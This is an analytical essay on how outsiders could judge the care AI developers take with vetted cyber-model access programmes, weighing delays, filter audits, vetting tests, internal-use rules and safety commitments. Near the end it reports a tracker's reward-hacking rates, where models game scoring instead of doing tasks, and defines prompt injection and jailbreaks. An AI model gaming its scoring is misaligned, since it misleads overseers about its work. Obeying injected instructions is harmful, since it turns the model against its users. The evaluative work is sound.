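None of the nine possible signals currently passes every test. An outside audit comes closest, and fails only because none of the three developers has published one for its programme. The first to publish one would send a strong signal, which would weaken as others followed.

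### Delays and public limits

A developer can't recover the time lost to a delay, so a delay should be good evidence of care if outsiders know that the developer chose it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 to allow time for testing. Almost any American developer would have complied, so complying is weak evidence of care, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The June suspension of Fable 5 is equally weak evidence about Anthropic.

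Anthropic's nine weeks with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's 27 days with Astra are more informative because the companies chose them. But a longer wait doesn't necessarily show more care. A company may have needed more time to build its safeguards, or it may have lost little by waiting because its computing capacity was limited or the wait brought good publicity. Knowing the release date each company had planned would help.

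OpenAI published its warning about Astra the day after reaching that conclusion, which at least gave outsiders a starting point. A company that cared only about a smooth launch could have investigated in private.

Limits on the public tier are easier to check because anyone with an account can test them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports large differences in how well four developers' public safeguards resisted attacks under identical conditions.

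A useful comparison of developers' filters needs two numbers, the share of dangerous requests they let through and the share of harmless ones they block. A careless developer can easily improve either number by letting the other get worse, but improving both takes research and testing. The total share of requests blocked is a poor measure by itself, because any developer could block every request that mentions a vulnerability. Even a cautious developer may start with a fairly crude filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

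### Vetting, records and appeals

An outsider can use Anthropic's lists of accepted evidence to judge what its programme demands on paper, but not how often a reviewer accepts a forged certificate or turns away a good tester. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. This is reassuring, but a developer could easily say it without vetting applicants well.

Even a small test of the decisions would reveal more about vetting than another page of requirements. With the developer's permission, an auditor could submit false applications. Suppose the auditor sends 20 and the reviewers reject them all. A programme that wrongly approved 30% of such applications would get that result less than once in a thousand tries. The auditor could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of wrongful approval is below about 14%. If the auditor sent only five and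 the reviewers rejected them all, the rate could still be as high as 45%.

Published counts would also help, but only with enough detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no numbers of refusals or revocations on their programme pages. Suppose one developer approved 900 of 1,000 applicants and another approved 400. The second would not necessarily be stricter, because it may have received hundreds of applications from hobbyists while the first took applications only through its sales staff. Google's programme works somewhat like the first, since applicants go through their Cloud account team, which could discourage unsuitable ones before they are counted.

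A lack of revocations is just as ambiguous, but an auditor could plant simulated misuse and record whether anyone noticed, and how quickly.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting whether safeguards are adequate for each major way a developer offers a model, because protection may differ between tiers of the same model. It also recommends that programmes for vetted scientists add oversight to make up for looser restrictions. A developer that followed this advice would publish separate results for its public tier and for each vetted one. The most permissive tier would probably matter most, although it has the fewest customers.

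A right of appeal is easy to offer and reveals little about misuse, but it affects risk indirectly because a wrongly rejected hospital may leave flaws unrepaired. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again, but its page describes no review by anyone outside the programme. OpenAI advises approved users to contact support when a clearly defensive request gets blocked, which may correct a filter's mistake but doesn't help rejected applicants.

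### The developers' own use

The break-in at Hugging Face began inside an AI developer, so rules for internal use directly affect risk. These rules also slow down the company's own researchers, and they are hard to check.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI's outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Other developers may do the same or worse, but they didn't say. Readers who mark OpenAI down for its answer and ignore its rivals' silence give every company a reason to disclose less. It would be fairer to treat a failure to answer as a bad sign too.

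The index also records whose use each framework covers. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment, but its safeguards for automated AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal use. If a model has reached the Critical level, or OpenAI expects it to, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework mainly covers models the company deploys externally, and Anthropic is still developing separate processes for some internal uses.

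Evaluators who work inside the companies could let outsiders check whether these written rules are followed. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of the practice. If both companies have evaluators, they could still differ in what the evaluators may see and whether they can publish without permission.

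*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a step that requires even less cooperation. A laboratory could, on its own, publish a governance map and a register of its decisions for every release. Rivals would gain little, because these documents would describe the laboratory's governance rather than its models' capabilities. The register would also let outsiders compare the laboratory's decisions with the reasons it gave at the time, which would make later excuses harder.

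### Commitments that depend on rivals

The value of a commitment becomes clear when keeping it puts the developer at a disadvantage, for instance because a competitor has dropped a similar one. GovAI describes Anthropic's original 2023 policy as a promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned such promises. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

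The remaining commitments differ. When Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model, it may consider how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, the decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic put commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix.

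OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' models. According to the index, OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, the company acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the others'. The public acknowledgement helps outsiders most, because they would know when the company had used the exception. But the index's reviewers note that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.

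Both companies can rewrite their own rules. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them issued between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can reflect learning, and a policy needs some revision to stay current, but it also means that the current wording binds the company only loosely.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the legal requirements there and in the EU. Under such laws, having a framework reveals less about a company, but breaking one has more serious consequences. A developer that put a strict rule about rivals in its legally required framework would therefore send a stronger signal than one that put the same rule in a blog post.

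### Risk policy and product design

Some differences between the vetted tiers come from the products the companies wanted to sell. A difference is probably of this kind if the company would have made the same choice for a harmless model.

CodeMender is a managed tool, which makes misuse harder, but this doesn't show that Google worried more about misuse than OpenAI did. Even if it had been no more worried, Google would have had good reason to run a small security model inside CodeMender, because the model was cheap. Google also later gave some defenders Argon without cyber safeguards.

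OpenAI also makes specialised cyber models partly as products. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more skilled, and professional testers pay for that skill. Keeping the model separate limits what a jailbreak of the public model can unlock, which is an advantage over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, whatever each company intended.

The choice of who gets access is closer to risk policy, but sales can influence it too. Google's terms exclude people working alone, perhaps because they are harder to vet or because Google sells the service through Cloud accounts. OpenAI does not offer reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra in Blue. This restriction frustrates customers who have already passed OpenAI's checks and has no obvious commercial purpose, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI judges the risk than Google's exclusion is of how Google does.

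### What outside ratings score

None of the 37 indicators in the latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, is specifically about vetted access. The closest is Risk Treatment, which covers access to models together with safeguards, safety evidence and continuous monitoring.

That indicator is one of four in its domain, and the domain is one of six. If reviewers weighted everything equally, the indicator would determine a twenty-fourth of a company's overall score. Raising it from an F to an A+ would then add 0.18 points, less than half the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28. Reviewers can choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. Nobody can work out from the published grades how reviewers judged vetted access.

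In the evidence collected under the indicator, the entry on Meta's mitigations mentions preferential access for defenders, which Meta had only proposed. Oddly, the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe classifiers, monitoring and safeguard reviews, but not the access tiers these companies already had in operation. This can happen because the entries summarise written frameworks, and a company can run a programme that its framework doesn't mention.

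The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Daybreak Blue and Red, the Fairwind Program and Anthropic's three tiers existed, so its evidence doesn't cover them. The institute also relied mainly on public information and couldn't independently verify companies' claims.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes another rating, by the startup Gray Swan, of how models behave. One test measured *reward hacking*, where a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best at resisting *prompt injection*, malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. A developer can lead on one risk and trail on another, and neither test measures how well it chooses its vetted users.

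A future index could add vetted access, but it would have to decide how to score open-weight developers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last in July, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. An indicator for vetting would invite the same complaint, because no developer can vet the users of a model whose weights it has published. Scoring how well each developer limits the dangerous capabilities it creates, with vetting as one method, would be fairer. Moonshot could then earn credit for filtering its training data, and a company with weak models wouldn't lose points for lacking a vetted-access tier it didn't need.

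### Whether execution already separates them

Some observers think the details of the programmes already distinguish the developers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (spring 2026) contrasted a model confined to "a small closed circle" with a trust-based programme that tries to reach more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* drew the same contrast in April and quoted OpenAI's Fouad Matin saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* told organisations in Australia and New Zealand that they could apply to OpenAI even though Anthropic had not invited them.

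In April this contrast passed two of the tests, because the programmes clearly differed and anyone could see how. It has not lasted, because by the autumn Anthropic offered individual defenders more than OpenAI did. Anyone who took broad access in April as a sign of OpenAI's character would have had to say the same of Anthropic six months later.

It was also never clear whether broad or restricted access was the more careful choice. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* itself notes that a closed model can reduce misuse but also narrows the benefit to defenders and leaves them dependent on the vendor's private choices. A careful developer could have chosen either, depending on how dangerous it thought the model was and how quickly it expected rivals to catch up. The likelihood ratio for broad access is therefore probably close to 1.

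The argument is stronger for other rows of the comparison, such as Anthropic's list of accepted proof, its 14-day wait and OpenAI's promise to acknowledge adjustments publicly. Details like these already matter to buyers, who need to know whether a programme accepts small firms or requires data retention. They are weaker evidence of how a company will behave under pressure, because Google could publish a list of accepted documents within a week, and outsiders can't yet confirm that Anthropic's researchers observe the wait.

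The commitments about rivals could become much more informative if a leading developer opened restricted hacking capabilities to everyone. OpenAI would have to acknowledge any loosening of its safeguards, and Anthropic's board and trust would have to approve any decision that rested mainly on what the rival had done. Outsiders could compare each company's conduct with its earlier written commitments when keeping them would mean losing customers.
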